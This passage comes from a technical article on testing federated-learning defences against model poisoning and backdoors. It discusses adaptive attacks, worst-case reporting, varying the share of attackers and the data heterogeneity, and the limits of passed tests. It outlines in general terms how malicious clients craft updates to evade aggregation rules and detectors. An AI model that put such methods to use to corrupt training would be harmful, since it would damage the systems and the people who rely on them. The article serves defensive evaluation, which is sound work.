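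*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) applies this method to systems in which clients randomise their updates to protect their data. The malicious clients train in reverse, searching for parameters that increase the model's error within the limits set by the privacy protocol and the aggregation rule. In tests on three protocols, three datasets and two kinds of network, these attacks did consistently more damage than the baseline attacks, so testing with the baselines alone would have overstated the protocols' robustness.

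Research on adversarial examples shows how hard this kind of testing is to do well. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all the original papers had already tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues defeated all 13, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a baseline model. The designers who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

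A common fault was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. The redesigned attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They often targeted the one or two components on which a complicated defence depended, and they used mathematical objectives that, when achieved, meant the model gave wrong answers. *ByzFL* instead maximises a distance, and a large distance does not necessarily mean that the model gives wrong answers.

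One of the 13 defences keeps only the strongest responses in each layer of the network. Small changes to the input alter which responses survive, so gradients become useless and attacks that rely on them fail, even though inputs that fool the model still exist. Defences in federated learning can mislead a tester in a similar way if they use random choices, such as the groups in bucketing. An attack optimised against one random grouping may fail in the next round, while one optimised against the average over many groupings may succeed.

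Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single strategy would have worked against every defence and that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. So a benchmark such as FLPoison or ByzFL can supply the standard attacks, but somebody still has to study each defence and try to break it.

That person should preferably not be the designer. The adaptive test in *FLDetector* modified one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, and an outside team built the attack in the table above. When designers have to do the job themselves, they can at least publish the attacks that failed so that others can build on them.

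### Varying the number of attackers and the data

A result for one share of malicious clients and one division of the data covers few of the conditions a defence may face. The tester should increase both the share of malicious clients and the heterogeneity of the data until the defence fails, and report where that happens. González and colleagues present such results as a grid, with the number of malicious clients on one axis and the heterogeneity of the data on the other.

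Tests should include more malicious clients than the operator tells the defence to expect. With random sampling, the number of malicious clients changes from round to round, and no operator knows it. In their tests of PoCQ, Abed and colleagues gave older rules such as Krum the true number of attackers. This made the comparison harder for PoCQ, but an operator who used the older rules' resulting accuracy as a forecast would be too optimistic.

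The range should also include the attacker shares that the operator considers realistic. A defence that fails at 30% may be adequate for a network where the attacker cannot exceed 1%. But a backdoor may need only a few poisoned updates, so a low share is not always an easy test.

Tests of heterogeneity should use more than one method of dividing the data among clients, because results on Fashion-MNIST differed by 16 points between the two methods. Data from real clients, such as the writers in FEMNIST, are better still. Chen and colleagues also suggest varying the clients' computing power and network connections, and testing on text and tables as well as images, because an attack that works on one kind of data may fail on another.

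### Reporting the worst case

Suppose a tester runs five attacks against two defences and measures the model's accuracy. These figures are invented.

| Attack | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 72% |
| 2 | 88% | 70% |
| 3 | 91% | 71% |
| 4 | 89% | 69% |
| 5 | 12% | 68% |
| Mean | 74% | 70% |
| Worst | 12% | 68% |

Defence B is better against an attacker who can choose the attack, because that attacker will use attack 5 against A. A has the better mean, but the mean would be the right measure only if attacks arrived at random, each as often as it appears in the table.

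The mean also depends on which attacks the tester includes. If the tester adds five more attacks like the first four, on which A scores 90% and B scores 71%, the means become 82% and 70.5%. A's lead grows from 4 to 11.5 points, although neither defence has changed and attack 5 still destroys A's model. The added attacks don't change either defence's worst result.

Many papers nevertheless report averages as their headline results. Abed and colleagues, for example, report that PoCQ improves average detection precision across five attacks by 49% on heterogeneous data. Readers cannot tell from that figure whether precision rose for every attack or rose greatly for some and fell for others.

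González and colleagues judge a defence by its worst result across several attacks. For each attack, their software records the model's highest accuracy during training, then reports the lowest of these figures. In their example, a trimmed mean combined with clipping and nearest-neighbour mixing did well against a tuned version of *A Little Is Enough* but did worse against two other attacks. They call the measure "attack-agnostic", although it covers only the attacks the user has chosen.

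Using the highest accuracy in each run is also too lenient. A model that reaches 70% in round 300 and ends at 10% would score 70%, but an operator who deploys the final model gets 10%. Chen and colleagues recommend averaging results over the last tenth of the rounds and reporting how much they vary. If a backdoor's success rate alternates between 95% and 15%, a report on the last round alone could give either figure. The average of 55%, with a standard deviation of 40 points, shows that the attack is unstable.

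The worst result across several attacks tends to overstate the harm, because it is likely to come from an unlucky run. Suppose 15 attacks are equally harmful, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points. The lowest of the 15 results will on average be about 3.5 points below the true value. The tester should therefore repeat the apparent worst attack with new random seeds and report the average of the new runs.

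For trained classifiers, *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends finding the worst attack for each image separately, since an attacker can treat every image differently. This does not carry over directly to poisoning, because a poisoning attack produces one model that handles every input. The natural equivalent is to find the worst attack for each training run. But an attacker can switch methods between rounds or assign different methods to different clients, so even the worst single method may understate the damage.

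An evaluation should report the lowest accuracy and the highest attack success rate separately, because a backdoor barely changes accuracy, and a model that has learned nothing may ignore the trigger. If the data are uneven, it should report results for each class and each client as well as the overall figures.

### The cost when nobody attacks

Most rounds in a real federation may contain no attacker, so the main drawback of a defence may be its effect on ordinary training. Suppose defence A reaches 92% accuracy without an attack and 12% under the worst attack, while B reaches 75% and 68%. If an attacker using the worst attack turns up with probability p, the expected accuracy is 92 − 80p for A and 75 − 7p for B, so B is better only if p is greater than about 23%. An operator might still prefer B at a lower probability, because a model with 12% accuracy could do harm out of proportion to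 its lost accuracy. Another might prefer A if staff would notice the collapse and restore an earlier model. Because the choice depends on more than the worst case, the report should include accuracy both without an attack and under the worst one.

Detectors also do harm when they remove honest clients. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* makes keeping honest clients in attack-free training an explicit goal. Abed and colleagues add that when a hospital is wrongly removed, the model permanently loses the contribution of its data. They therefore suspend clients temporarily on statistical evidence and remove them permanently only for provable rule violations.

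Testers should also compare a defence with the simplest alternative that uses the same amount of client computation. FedRecover tries to repair a poisoned model after the server has identified the attackers. It repeats the training without them, using stored updates to estimate most of what the honest clients would have sent. In one comparison by Khan and colleagues, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy when clients computed exact updates for the equivalent of 40 rounds. Training from scratch with the honest clients for 40 rounds reached about 80%. A test that only compared FedRecover with the poisoned model would have missed this weakness. FedRecover also needed about 200 gigabytes of stored updates in an MNIST experiment.

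### What a passed test leaves open

One successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails in the setting tested, but passing a test shows only that the defence withstands the attacks tried, at the strengths tried. The lowest accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy that the defence can guarantee, and a better attack can only lower it. *Obfuscated Gradients* says that a strong defence must also withstand future attacks within its threat model, and no finite set of experiments can establish that.

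Even if future attacks came at random from the same pool as the test attacks, passing 15 independent tests would show, with 95% confidence, only that a defence fails against fewer than about 18% of attacks from that pool. Real attackers do not choose at random. They can read the paper, see which 15 attacks the defence stopped and look for one it does not stop.
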